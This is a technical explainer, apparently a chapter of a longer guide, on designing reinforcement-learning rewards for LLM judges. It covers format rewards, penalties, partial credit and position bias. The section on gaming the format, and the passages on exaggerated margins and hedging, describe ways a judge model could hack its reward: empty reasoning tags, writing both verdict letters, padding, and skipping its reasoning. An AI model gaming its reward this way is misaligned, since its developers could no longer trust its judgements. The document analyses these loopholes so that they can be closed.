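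Developers who use a gate therefore need a judge that can already produce the layout. Teaching it may not take many examples. Jia and colleagues started with a base model, which had not had the usual training to follow instructions, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 judgements written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did this to make early reinforcement learning more stable and to get more detailed criteria, but the examples also demonstrated the layout.

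Jiao and colleagues' reward combines features of a gate and a bonus. A right verdict earns 0, a wrong one −10, and a malformed judgement −100, whatever its verdict. As with a gate, a right verdict can't make up for a bad format. But a malformed judgement scores lower than a well-formed wrong one, so the model can still learn the format from a group with no right verdicts. If all eight judgements in a group are wrong and four are malformed, the well-formed ones get an advantage of +1 and the malformed ones −1, the same as with a bonus.

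The large penalty was meant to make the judge learn the layout first, but it can also reinforce wrong verdicts. Take a group with four right verdicts, three wrong ones and one malformed judgement. The mean reward is −16.25 and the standard deviation is about 32. The right verdicts get an advantage of +0.51 and the malformed judgement gets −2.62. The wrong verdicts get +0.20, because the malformed judgement lowers the mean below their reward of −10. Training then makes the wrong judgements more likely. Any penalty smaller than 50 for the malformed judgement would have kept their advantage negative in this group.

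The side effect disappears as the judge learns the layout. When all eight judgements are well formed, rewards of 0 and −10 lead to the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. The side effect would last longer for a judge that often breaks the layout or hits the length limit.

### Does a format reward improve the judge?

Whitehouse and colleagues tested this on their 8-billion-parameter judge. They trained one version with a reward only for correct verdicts and another with an added reward for putting the reasoning in its tags. The table also shows a third version, which had no format reward and used a different prompt that asked the judge to write an evaluation plan and then carry it out. The scores come from the July 2025 version of their paper.

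| Test | Verdict only | With format reward | Different prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | 60.3 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 59.2 | 58.3 | 58.9 |
| RewardBench | 85.7 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| JudgeBench | 42.0 | 40.3 | 44.3 |
| RM-Bench | 73.4 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| FollowBenchEval | 48.3 | 49.3 | 50.2 |

The format reward did not help, but it probably did little harm. The score fell by six pairs out of 350 on JudgeBench and rose by two pairs out of 205 on FollowBenchEval. The fall on RM-Bench is a little larger than sampling error would normally produce, but changing the prompt lowered the score by the same amount. Differences of this size could easily come from any small change in training.

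Chen and colleagues also tried a format reward and found no significant difference in performance, so they reward only the verdict. They explain that their models had already learned to format judgements before reinforcement learning began. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) also leaves format out of the reward, giving +1 for choosing the right answer and −1 otherwise. It starts from models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which should already separate their reasoning from their answers.

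Layout still matters, but a reward for the verdict already contains a format check, because a verdict that the program can't find earns no more than a wrong one. Whitehouse and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter judge with no format reward in its main recipe and a KL coefficient of zero, and it still scored higher than their smaller judge on every test in the table. However, it began as a model trained to follow instructions, so the reward only had to preserve a layout that the model could already produce from a prompt.

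Jiao and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that their own judge needed format checks. When they removed the checks, the judge began to skip its reasoning and write little more than the final answer. The version with strict checks and a simple right-or-wrong reward scored highest of the designs they compared. They also argue that the checks make the feedback clearer, because without them a judge gets the same penalty for bad reasoning as for messy output.

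These results conflict less than they seem to, because the layouts require different things. Whitehouse and colleagues' tags only mark where the reasoning begins and ends. Their judges kept writing about 500 tokens of reasoning without a reward for the tags, so a format reward had little to add. Jiao and colleagues' layout requires the judge to choose criteria, list problems and then look again. Those steps improve its accuracy. Removing the second turn from their 14-billion-parameter judge lowered its score on RMB, a benchmark covering 49 real-world scenarios, by 3.7 points. Their format check enforces these steps as well as the position of the verdict.

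The reward for correct verdicts probably failed to preserve the steps that help the judge reach them partly because many pairs are easy. If the judge picks the better answer with or without careful reasoning, both kinds of judgement earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the longer kind. GRPO's averaging over tokens can even favour the shorter kind, since each token in a correct 50-token judgement gets ten times the weight of a token in a correct 500-token one. Jiao and colleagues also used a KL coefficient of only 0.001, which did little to keep the judge close to its original behaviour.

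A developer probably doesn't need a format reward if the starting model follows instructions well and the output only needs a readable verdict. There is more reason to use one with a base model, or when the required format includes steps that the judge might otherwise skip.

### How a judge can game the format

The only shortcut documented here in training a judge is skipping the reasoning, which appeared when Jiao and colleagues removed the checks. The ways of gaming a check that is in place are deduced from how the rewards work.

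The simplest way to game a format check is to write the tags and put almost nothing between them. A program that looks only for tags would accept a single sentence of reasoning, or none. Jiao and colleagues' layout is more detailed, but their prompt lets the judge write "None identified" where it finds no problems in an answer. A judge could write that for both answers, pick one, and still follow the layout.

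A stricter program could require some content in each part, as well as a quotation from each answer, and check that the quoted words occur there. Chen and colleagues' prompt already asks for quotations in separate tags, which would make them easy to find. This would catch empty reasoning, but a judge could still copy a sentence from each answer without evaluating either one. A minimum length is even easier to satisfy, because the judge can pad its reasoning. Format checks can establish that the judge wrote something, but a developer who wants good reasons has to reward their quality directly.

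A judge could also give two verdicts. If the program searches the whole judgement for the labelled letter in double square brackets, a judge that writes both letters gets a reward of 1 on every pair, while a judge that gives one verdict and is right five times in eight averages 0.625. Reinforcement learning would quickly teach the judge to write both letters. Reading only the first or only the last verdict removes this advantage, but the program can still misread a judgement that gives one verdict. For example, if the judge quotes an answer that contains "A" before giving its verdict, a program that takes the first match will read the quotation as the verdict.

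The remedy is to accept exactly one verdict, in a fixed place after the reasoning, and treat anything else as malformed. Jiao and colleagues also use stop strings, which are set phrases that end the judge's output as soon as it writes them. A stop string placed directly after the verdict prevents the judge from adding a second verdict.

The last problem, credit for tidy but wrong judgements, can arise without the judge gaming the reward. It occurs whenever a format bonus is in use and every verdict in a group is wrong. Training then pushes the judge strongly towards neatness on the pairs it finds hardest, and makes all the words of the neat judgements more likely, including the bad arguments. Whitehouse and colleagues report slightly lower scores with a format reward, which is consistent with this, but the difference is too small to confirm it.

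A gate solves this problem once the judge has learned the layout. Developers who prefer a bonus can drop it at that point, or stop dividing by the standard deviation so that a small bonus stays small. Jia and colleagues use another remedy, which earlier work introduced for a different purpose. They sample more prompts than they need and discard those on which the judge's verdicts are all right or all wrong. Groups in which the rewards differ only because of layout are therefore left out of the update. This method depends on a judge that follows the layout from the start, because it also discards the groups from which the judge could have learned the layout through a bonus.

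## How should right and wrong verdicts be scored?

Most developers use a sparse outcome reward, which gives a judge a single number for a whole response that may be 500 tokens long. The number is easy to compute and doesn't require anyone to define good reasoning. But developers still have to decide how much to penalize a wrong verdict and whether to give any credit for a tie or a near miss.

### DeepSeek's rule

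Liu and colleagues apply the sparse reward to a judge that writes scores instead of a letter. Their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, reads a question with any number of answers and gives each answer a whole number from 1 to 10. With two or more answers, the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } S_{\text{best}}>S_i \text{ for every other answer } i\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $S_{\text{best}}$ is the score of the answer that the label marks as best. A tie for first place earns −1, the same as picking the wrong answer. Nothing else about the scores matters. If the first of three answers is the best, scores of 9, 2 and 8 earn +1, and so do 4, 3 and 1, while 8, 8 and 1 earn −1. For a single answer, the judge earns +1 only if its score equals the labelled score exactly. Liu and colleagues restricted that form to questions with checkable answers, which they labelled 1 if correct and 0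 if not.

The table shows how reinforcement learning on 237,000 examples affected two versions of the judge, one of which had not previously been trained on example judgements.

| Test | No example judgements, before → after | With example judgements, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.5 → 84.0 | 84.5 → 86.0 |
| PPE, human preferences | 61.8 → 63.2 | 64.1 → 64.7 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 57.8 → 59.4 | 59.6 → 59.8 |
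| RMB | 63.1 → 68.0 | 67.0 → 69.0 |
| Average | 66.1 → 68.7 | 68.8 → 69.9 |

The 2.6-point rise in the first column is the best evidence here that a sparse reward can teach a model to judge. It nearly equals the 2.7 points that the judge gained from imitating 186,000 filtered judgements. In both columns, scores rose most on RMB, which includes questions with more than two answers. On those questions, RMB marks the judge correct only if it picks the best answer, which is also what the reward measures.

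These scores come from greedy decoding, in which the judge always writes its most probable next word. When Liu and colleagues sampled a single judgement instead, reinforcement learning after the warm-up barely changed the average score, from 67.8 to 67.9. When they sampled eight judgements and added up their scores, it raised the average from 69.3 to 70.6. Training may have left individual judgements about as error-prone as before but made their errors less alike, so that more of them cancelled out.

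### Does a wrong verdict need a penalty?

Liu and colleagues give −1 for a wrong verdict, and Whitehouse and colleagues give 0. The first looks harsher, but under standard GRPO the two schemes are identical. Suppose a right verdict earns $a$, a wrong one earns $b$, and a share $q$ of the group is right. The mean reward is $b+(a-b)q$ and the standard deviation is $(a-b)\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so the advantages are

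$$A_{\text{right}}=\frac{(a-b)(1-q)}{(a-b)\sqrt{q(1-q)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

Both $a$ and $b$ cancel. With five right verdicts in eight, each right verdict gets an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one gets −1.29, whether a wrong verdict scores 0, −1 or −100. If the developers subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, changing the rewards from 1/0 to +1/−1 doubles every advantage, which has much the same effect as a larger learning rate and a weaker KL penalty.

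The equivalence holds only when there are exactly two outcomes, so it fails if some judgements have no readable verdict. Here are the advantages in a group with four right verdicts, three wrong ones and one unreadable judgement.

| Reward for right / wrong / unreadable | Right | Wrong | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 / −1 / −1 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 / −1 / 0 | +0.94 | −1.21 | −0.13 |
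| 1 / 0 / −1 | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 |

The third row shows the dangerous scoring scheme, which a developer could create accidentally by adding a penalty for wrong verdicts to a program that gives 0 when it finds no verdict. On a pair that the judge nearly always gets wrong, a group might contain seven wrong verdicts and one unreadable judgement. The unreadable judgement would have an advantage of +2.65 and the wrong ones −0.38, so training would teach the judge to avoid giving a verdict on hard pairs.

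Whitehouse and colleagues tested a penalty on their 8-billion-parameter judge. The last column of the table gives the range of scores across six other versions of that judge, made by changing the prompt, the output format, the format reward, the KL penalty or the variety of its sampling.

| Test | No penalty | Penalty for wrong verdicts | Six other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preferences | 60.3 | 60.0 | 59.1–60.7 |
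| PPE, checkable answers | 59.2 | 59.1 | 58.3–59.7 |
| RewardBench | 85.7 | 85.4 | 84.1–85.8 |
| JudgeBench | 42.0 | 44.9 | 39.4–44.3 |
| RM-Bench | 73.4 | 70.8 | 69.8–72.3 |
| FollowBenchEval | 48.3 | 42.0 | 41.0–50.2 |

They concluded that the penalty makes the judge marginally worse, but the evidence for even that is weak. The gain on JudgeBench is ten pairs out of 350 and the loss on FollowBenchEval is thirteen out of 205, and sampling error can easily produce either. RM-Bench has about 4,000 comparisons, so its fall of 2.6 points is harder to attribute to chance in the choice of test questions. But the version without a penalty scored higher on RM-Bench than all seven alternatives, including several that had no obvious reason to score lower. That run may have scored well on this benchmark by chance, in which case any second run would have looked like a decline.

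The algebra supports the same conclusion. If Whitehouse and colleagues' version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, the penalty could have had an effect only through unreadable judgements. They don't report the size of the penalty or the reward for an unreadable judgement, so this explanation can't be checked. A developer who counts unreadable verdicts as wrong has no reason to expect a penalty to have any effect.

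### Groups without a signal

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose verdicts are all right or all wrong. If each judgement of a pair is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $G$ judgements agree with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

Liu and colleagues sample four judgements per example and Whitehouse and colleagues five, so the share of wasted groups can be large.

| Chance that a judgement is right | 4 judgements | 5 judgements | 8 judgements | 16 judgements |
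|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 6% | 1% | under 1% |
| 75% | 32% | 24% | 10% | 1% |
| 90% | 66% | 59% | 43% | 19% |

Larger groups are less likely to be wasted, but they require more judgements. With eight judgements at $p=0.9$, a developer can form one group of eight, which has a 57% chance of providing a signal, or two groups of four on different pairs, each with a 34% chance. The two small groups yield 0.69 useful groups on average, compared with 0.57 for the large one, although advantage estimates are noisier in small groups. Liu and colleagues chose groups of four as a compromise between efficiency and performance.

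The table also understates the problem, because pairs differ in difficulty. Suppose a judge is right on 75% of its verdicts because it always gets half the pairs right and guesses at random on the other half. With eight judgements per pair, just over 50% of groups have no signal, compared with 10% if the judge had a 75% chance of being right on every pair.

Filtering out easy pairs before training helps only partly. Liu and colleagues dropped every example from their reinforcement learning data that a smaller model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, got right in all three tries. This filter is rough because a pair that the smaller model gets right 75% of the time has a 42% chance of being dropped. A filter applied once also can't remove pairs that become easy as the judge improves.

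Jia and colleagues instead used dynamic sampling, which discards pairs without mixed results throughout training. This kept every batch full of useful groups, but late in training more than 95% of pairs were being discarded, so the judge had to generate at least twenty groups for each useful one. Training became so slow that they stopped it before accuracy on their test set had clearly levelled off.

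The 95% discard rate may mean that the judge had learned its roughly 10,000 training pairs, but a group also provides no signal when all its verdicts are wrong. The judge was right on only 57.5% of pairs in one of Jia and colleagues' writing tests and 54.8% in the other. Voting over eight judgements raised these scores by only 1.7 and 2.8 points, which suggests that the judge repeated the same verdict, right or wrong, on many test pairs. More sampling would not help with pairs the judge consistently gets wrong, because it almost never produces the correct verdict that training needs to reinforce.

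Developers could try to keep the judge's verdicts varied. When Whitehouse and colleagues added an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over more possible next words, their judge wrote longer and more repetitive judgements. Its scores fell on all six tests, by 1.6 points on RewardBench and 5.9 on FollowBenchEval. The bonus encourages variety in every word rather than specifically in the verdict, where it is missing.

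### What a guess earns

A judge that tosses a coin between two answers is right half the time. Its average reward is 0.5 under the 1/0 scheme and 0 under +1/−1. This difference has no effect on training, as the previous derivation shows. The problem under both schemes is that a correct guess receives the same reward as a verdict based on a correct analysis.

The judge in the earlier example always picks the better answer in half the pairs and picks at random in the rest. Of every 100 verdicts, 75 are right, and a third of those are right by chance. When the judge always picks the better answer, all eight verdicts in a group are right, so the group gives no training signal. When it picks at random, more than 99% of groups contain both right and wrong verdicts. Nearly all the training signal therefore comes from pairs on which the judge's reasons have nothing to do with its verdict.

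Training on pairs where the judge is guessing makes the labelled verdict more likely, so the judge can memorize that the second answer won. It also reinforces whatever rationale came before a lucky guess. The reward selects for something that carries over to new pairs only when some rationales lead to the right verdict more often than others. You can't tell from a group of mixed right and wrong verdicts whether this is happening or the judge is just guessing, and a filter that selects pairs of medium difficulty will also keep the pairs where it guesses.

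Guessing earns the reward less often when the judge must pick the best of several answers. A random choice is right 50% of the time with two answers and 25% with four. Under DeepSeek's rule the rates are slightly lower, because ties count as wrong. Random whole-number scores from 1 to 10 earn +1 with probability 45% for two answers and about 20% for four. But using larger sets of answers requires labels for them, and most preference collections contain only pairs.

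### Ties and margins

Liu and colleagues' rule treats a tie as an error, which teaches the judge to separate answers even if it detects no difference between them. The reward for the pointwise version of J1 also discourages ties, because Whitehouse and colleagues give it only when the two separate scores agree with the label. On PPE's checkable questions, the 8-billion-parameter model gave both answers the same score 25.1% of the time before training and 9.4% afterwards. Whitehouse and colleagues also found that ties became rarer as they averaged more scores for each answer. This probably accounts for much of the 70-billion-parameter pointwise judge's improvement with averaging. It picked the answer that people preferred on 50.6% of pairs when it used a single score per answer, and on 65.1% when it used the average of 32.

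Jia and colleagues are more lenient. Their judge earns 1 for scoring the better text higher, −1 for scoring it lower, and 0 for a tie. They then reduce the reward for narrow wins. If $m$ is the labelled text's lead, then

$$r=\frac{m}{2}\quad\text{when } 0<m<2$$

and the judge earns the full 1 for a lead of two points or more. Scores of 7.5 and 7.0 in the right order earn 0.25. They introduced this margin because their judge had trouble telling similar texts apart, and they wanted it to respond more strongly to small differences.

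The penalty for a wrong verdict doesn't shrink in the same way, which gives the judge a reason to exaggerate. Suppose it is 70% sure that the first text is better. On average, a two-point lead earns 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.40, a tie earns 0, and a half-point lead, which would be a fair way to express a close call, earns 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.125. The judge therefore does best by claiming a large difference every time.

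Within a group, rewarding the margin can even make training discourage a right verdict. For example, if five of eight judgements are right by at least two points, one is right by half a point and two are wrong, the mean reward is 0.41 and the standard deviation is 0.85. The advantage is +0.70 for each verdict that is right by at least two points and −1.66 for each wrong one. The verdict that is right by half a point has an advantage of −0.18, so training makes it less likely.

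Jia and colleagues train the policy only on which text scored higher, so exaggerated margins do little harm in their own use of the judge. They lacked the resources to study the judge's settings systematically, so it isn't known whether the margin improved its accuracy. Dynamic sampling discards groups in which every verdict was right, so the judge can't learn from the different rewards that narrow and clear wins earn in those groups.

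Developers who want the judge to report its confidence honestly need a reward that punishes overconfidence as well. They could have the judge state a probability $q$ that the first answer is better and give it a reward of $1-(y-q)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the first answer is labelled better and 0 if not. A judge that is 70% sure gets an average reward of 0.79 by stating 70%, 0.75 by stating 50% and 0.70 by stating 100%. Statisticians call a rule that gives the highest average reward for stating one's actual confidence a proper scoring rule.

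Sometimes the label itself is a tie. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that chooses between A, B and tie. If 10% of labels are ties, a judge that never declares one can still be right on 90% of examples. The paper therefore reports macro-F1 as well as plain agreement with the labels. For each verdict, F1 combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of that verdict's true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages the three scores equally, so ties count as much as A or B even when they are rare.

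Yang and colleagues also use reinforcement learning to reward the judge for consistency, which is different from agreement with the label. The judge evaluates the same answers separately and side by side, and it gets a higher reward when the results are consistent. For example, scoring A at 6 and B at 8 but then preferring A in a direct comparison is inconsistent. On its own, this reward would be easy to game, since a judge could be perfectly consistent by giving every answer a 5 and calling every comparison a tie. Yang and colleagues make that less likely by applying the reward to a model they have already trained on labelled judgements.

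They compared the finished 8-billion-parameter judge with a version that skipped this stage.

| Test | Agreement, without → with | Macro-F1, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| PandaLM, human labels | 74.5 → 76.8 | 69.5 → 72.2 |
| JudgeLM | 76.8 → 78.8 | 64.0 → 66.8 |
| FairJudge's own benchmark | 68.9 → 71.5 | 59.7 → 67.6 |

Agreement rises by two to three points on all three tests. Macro-F1 rises by eight points on FairJudge's own benchmark, probably because the judge learned to give a less common verdict that it had been missing. That benchmark comes from the same process as the training data, so the human-labelled test is better evidence. The finished judge still often contradicts itself. Its separate and side-by-side results agree on 65.5% of examples, compared with 60.6% for the model that Yang and colleagues started from.

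### Partial credit for near misses

When labels are scores, a judge can be wrong by a little or a lot. An exact-match reward ignores the difference. DeepSeekMath-V2's judge marks mathematical proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and DeepSeek rewards it with one minus the distance to the label:

$$r=1-|s-s^*|$$

where $s$ is the judge's score and $s^*$ the labelled one. A judge that gives 0.5 to a worthless proof earns 0.5, and one that gives it full marks earns 0.

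Partial credit provides a training signal for some groups that would otherwise have none. Suppose the label is 0, and three of eight judgements give a score of 0.5 while five give 1. An exact-match reward is 0 for all eight, so the judge learns nothing from them. The distance reward gives the three closer judgements an advantage of +1.29 and the others −0.77, so the judge moves toward the right score before it has ever produced it.

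The cost is that the middle score becomes a safe choice. Imagine a proof with one suspicious step. If the step is valid, the proof deserves full marks, and if it isn't, the proof is worthless. The judge can't tell, and the true score is 0, 0.5 or 1 with probabilities 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45. Under the distance reward, a score of 0.5 earns

$$0.45\times0.5+0.1\times1+0.45\times0.5=0.55$$

on average, while a score of 0 or 1 earns $0.45+0.1\times0.5=0.50$. The judge does best by choosing the score that is right only a tenth of the time. Under exact match, either extreme would earn 0.45 and the middle 0.10.

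In general, an exact-match reward favours the most probable score and a distance reward favours the median. Under a distance reward, raising the score slightly gains reward if the true score is higher and loses the same amount if it is lower, so the judge should adjust its score until the two are equally likely. The middle score is therefore best only when neither extreme has a probability above one half. If the lowest, middle and highest scores had probabilities of 0.55, 0.1 and 0.35, a score of 0 would earn 0.60 on average and the middle score only 0.55.

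The reward for a near miss determines whether a model earns more by hedging. Let $h$ be the reward for being half a point off, with 1 for an exact match and 0 for being a full point off. For the doubtful proof, the middle score earns an expected $0.1+0.9h$ and either extreme earns $0.45+0.1h$, so hedging earns more when $h$ is above about 0.44.

| Reward for being half a point off | Middle score earns | Extreme score earns |
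|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact match) | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 (distance) | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 (squared distance) | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The distance reward lies just above the threshold. A reward that decays faster at first, such as one that gives 0.25 for an error of half a point, still distinguishes a near miss from a total miss but removes the incentive to hedge in this example. Squared distance makes hedging more attractive, because it penalises small errors least and favours the average of the possible scores. None of these curves is right for every task. A cautious estimate in the middle may be useful if the true score can lie anywhere on a scale, but for a proof that is either valid or invalid, it hides the judge's uncertainty about the decisive step.

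Distance has another weakness when the judge's job is to rank answers. Suppose two answers have labelled scores of 7 and 6. A judge that gives both a 6 is off by one point in total but ranks them equally. A judge that gives them 9 and 4 is off by four points but ranks them correctly. The first judge would get the higher reward under distance alone, but the lower one under DeepSeek-GRM's rule. Developers can reward both scores and ranking, as NVIDIA's researchers did for *Nemotron 3 Nano*. The weights then determine how far accurate scores can offset a wrong order.

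A judge can learn usable scores without any partial credit. Liu and colleagues tested theirs on ReaLMistake, a benchmark where the judge sees one answer at a time and must detect whether it contains an error. They measured how often a sound answer would score higher than a flawed one, counting ties as half. DeepSeek-GRM reached 72.2%, compared with 65.8% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and 69.3% for their scalar model. Averaging over eight judgements raised its result to 74.4%. Part of that ability may come from the single-answer, exact-match examples in its training data. Still, most developers have comparisons rather than scores as labels, and this result gives them a reason not to collect scores just so they can base the reward on how close the judge's score is.

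## How can the reward stop a judge from favouring an answer's position?

The order in which a pairwise judge reads two answers can decide its verdict, a tendency researchers call position bias. Suppose the prompt for the percentage question shows the correct "12" first and the friendly "15" second, and the judge picks the first answer. A program then swaps the two answers and runs the judge again. The judge again picks the first answer, which is now the wrong one. Its verdict has flipped, meaning that it prefers a different answer after the swap.

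Whitehouse and colleagues found that swapping the order of the answers often flipped the verdict of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model from which they trained their smaller J1 judge. On PPE's checkable questions, it picked the better answer 54.7% of the time in one order and 54.1% in the other. These figures are similar because the better answer comes first about half the time in either order, so a preference for one position helps about as often as it hurts. But the model was right in both orders on only 30.2% of pairs, and its verdict flipped on 44.1%, compared with 50% for a judge that chose at random.

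A judge may change its verdict when the answers swap places because it is guessing, not only because it favours a position. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared 11 judges and found that the judges contradicted themselves more on hard reasoning problems than on easier tasks. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of guessing. The two causes are related, since a judge that can't tell which answer is better may choose by position.

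The favoured position also varies between models. When Jia and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score pairs of texts in both orders, it gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. Their own judge favoured the second text, even though they fine-tuned it only on pairs that Claude had judged correctly in both orders.

### What a position habit earns

If the training data contains every pair in both orders, a judge that always picks the first answer is right in one order and wrong in the other. Under a plain verdict reward it averages 1/2, the same as random guessing. If the reward requires correct verdicts in both orders, this judge gets 0, while random guessing averages 1/4.

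More generally, let a judge be right with probability $m+d$ when the better answer comes first and $m-d$ when it comes second. Its average accuracy is $m$, whatever the size of the bias $d$. If the two verdicts are independent, the chance that both are right is

$$(m+d)(m-d)=m^2-d^2$$

A judge that is right 60% of the time in each order earns 0.36 under the stricter reward. One that is right 80% of the time in one order and 40% in the other earns 0.32, even though both judges have the same average accuracy.

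The plain reward discourages position bias only on pairs where the judge can tell the answers apart. This also requires training data in which the better answer comes first about half the time, so that picking by position gets about 50% of verdicts right. A judge that can get 60% right by comparing the answers then loses reward if it picks by position.

Requiring both verdicts to be right has two weaknesses. First, it favours any rule that ignores order, including bad ones. A judge that always picks the longer answer keeps its verdict when the answers are swapped, so if the longer answer is better half the time, the judge's average reward is 1/2, twice what random guessing would get. Second, the reward can't correct a judge that always picks the first answer. All that judge's rewards are 0, so GRPO has no differences to learn from. The plain reward has the same problem if each order forms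 its own group, because the verdicts are all right in one group and all wrong in the other.

### J1's consistency reward

The J1 prompt includes an instruction not to let the order of the answers influence the decision. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried three ways of training the 8-billion-parameter judge on their constructed pairs. The first used each pair in a single random order. The second used both orders and rewarded each verdict separately. The third also used both orders, but gave a reward of 1 only if both verdicts were correct. The results on PPE's checkable questions are below.

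| Training | Right in original order | Right after swap | Right in both | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 54.1 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| One random order | 58.3 | 57.6 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Both orders | 59.2 | 58.4 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Both orders, consistency reward | 58.4 | 58.2 | 43.9 | 28.7 |

Showing the judge both orders made almost no difference on this test. The consistency reward made the judge's choices more stable, but not more accurate on average. It reduced flips by 8.1 points, while accuracy in the original order fell from 59.2% to 58.4%. The share of pairs the judge got right in both orders rose by 4.8 points, so the other 3.3 points of flips must have become pairs it got wrong in both orders or verdicts that a program couldn't read.

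On JudgeBench, training on both orders raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 36.6% to 42.0%. Adding the consistency reward raised it to 45.4%, or twelve more pairs out of 350. However, the consistency reward may have reversed the judge's position bias instead of removing it. Without this reward, the judge scored 63.1% in the original order and 51.4% after the swap. With it, the judge scored 52.3% and 64.6%, a gap of about the same size in the opposite direction.

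The consistency reward discourages position bias because a right verdict earns 1 only when the judge is also right with the answers in the other order. For the judge that is right 80% of the time when the better answer comes first and 40% when it comes second, a right verdict earns 0.4 on average in the first case and 0.8 in the second. The training signal is therefore stronger in the order where the judge is weaker. The drawback is noise, since a well-reasoned verdict can earn nothing because of a mistake in a separate judgement.

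### J4R's shared comparison

Xu and colleagues keep the plain verdict reward and change the group that GRPO compares. Their reasoning is that the two orders pose the same problem, so GRPO should treat them as one starting state. They sample 32 judgements of each pair, 16 in each order, and calculate two advantages for every judgement. One compares its reward with the 16 from the same order, and the other compares it with all 32. The update uses the sum:

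$$A=\frac{r-\text{mean}_{\text{order}}}{\text{std}_{\text{order}}}+\frac{r-\text{mean}_{\text{both}}}{\text{std}_{\text{both}}}$$

A judge that favours the first position might be right in 15 of 16 judgements when the better answer comes first and in 5 of 16 when it comes second. If all the judgements follow the layout, the advantages are as follows.

| Judgement | Within one order | Across both orders | Sum |
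|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer first, right (15) | +0.26 | +0.77 | +1.03 |
| Better answer first, wrong (1) | −3.87 | −1.29 | −5.16 |
| Better answer second, right (5) | +1.48 | +0.77 | +2.26 |
| Better answer second, wrong (11) | −0.67 | −1.29 | −1.97 |

A right verdict that goes against the judge's bias gets more than twice the advantage of one that agrees with the bias. The shared comparison also gives a training signal to a judge that always picks the first answer, because its 16 right verdicts get +1 and its 16 wrong ones get −1. Training then makes "first" more likely in one prompt and less likely in the other, and only a judge that responds to the answers themselves can make both changes.

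Xu and colleagues tested this on CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, with about 10,000 pairs of answers to logic and mathematics problems. ReasoningJudgeBench is their own benchmark of 1,483 pairs. "Same answer" is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders.

| Training | JudgeBench, right in both | JudgeBench, same answer | ReasoningJudgeBench, right in both | ReasoningJudgeBench, same answer |
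|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 68.9 | 37.7 | 68.6 |
| GRPO, one order per pair, balanced | 52.0 | 73.4 | 41.3 | 75.5 |
| GRPO, both orders separately, twice the training time | 51.7 | 77.7 | 42.0 | 78.0 |
| Shared comparison only | 49.1 | 69.4 | 38.0 | 68.6 |
| J4R, both comparisons | 56.9 | 81.1 | 45.0 | 80.5 |

J4R scored highest on every measure and took no longer to train than the balanced version. The shared comparison on its own barely helped. One likely reason is that when one order is much easier, the comparison mostly reflects which order a judgement came from rather than how good it was compared with other judgements of the same prompt.

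The gains are smaller if developers use the judge in only one order. A flipped pair contains one right and one wrong verdict, so average accuracy in a single order is the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders plus half the share that flipped. By that measure, J4R raised accuracy from 64.7% to 66.3% on JudgeBench and from 53.4% to 54.8% on ReasoningJudgeBench. As with J1, most of the improvement came from replacing flips with stable verdicts.

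The result also varied with group size. With 24 judgements per pair instead of 32, J4R was right in both orders on 40.7% of ReasoningJudgeBench, slightly below ordinary GRPO with balanced data and groups of 32. With 64 judgements, it reached 44.7%. The jump from 24 to 32, with no further gain at 64, could mean that the method needs a minimum group size, but it could also be variation between training runs.

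### Reweighting by batch

Jia and colleagues correct for position across a whole batch. They count how often the judge prefers the first text and how often it prefers the second, then scale the advantages of right verdicts. When the better text came first, they multiply the advantage by

$$\frac{\text{number of verdicts for the second text}}{\text{batch size}/2}$$

One method multiplies the advantage of each correct verdict by the number of verdicts favouring the other position, divided by half the total number of verdicts. If 60 of 100 verdicts favour the first text, the advantage of a correct verdict for a first text is multiplied by 40/50 = 0.8, and that of a correct verdict for a second text by 60/50 = 1.2. Advantages for wrong verdicts stay the same.

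In the experiment, reinforcement learning moved the judge's rate of choosing the second text towards 50% even without this weighting, because the training data was balanced. The weighting made that rate vary less from batch to batch. A steadier rate near 50% is weak evidence of a better judge, since a judge that chose at random would also pick each position half the time, yet would change its verdict on half the pairs when the texts were swapped. A judge could also favour the first text in essays and the second in advertisements, and the two biases would cancel in the overall rate. The weighting takes little compute, but it corrects only an overall preference for one position.

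### Scoring each answer alone

Pointwise judges avoid position bias altogether. J1's pointwise judge scores each answer separately from 0 to 10, in steps as small as 0.1, and both judgements receive a reward of 1 if the better answer scores higher.

On PPE's checkable questions, the 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly, while the pairwise judge with the consistency reward was right in both orders on 43.9%. This comparison favours the pointwise judge, because random scores would rank almost half the pairs correctly, but random verdicts would be right in both orders only a quarter of the time. A fairer comparison gives half credit for a tie or for a verdict that flips when the answers are swapped, since breaking the tie at random or showing the answers in a random order would give the right verdict half the time.

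| Judge | Fully right | Flips or ties | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B pairwise, consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 58.3 |
| 8B pointwise | 53.8 | 9.4 | 58.5 |
| 70B pairwise, both orders | 61.2 | 21.9 | 72.2 |
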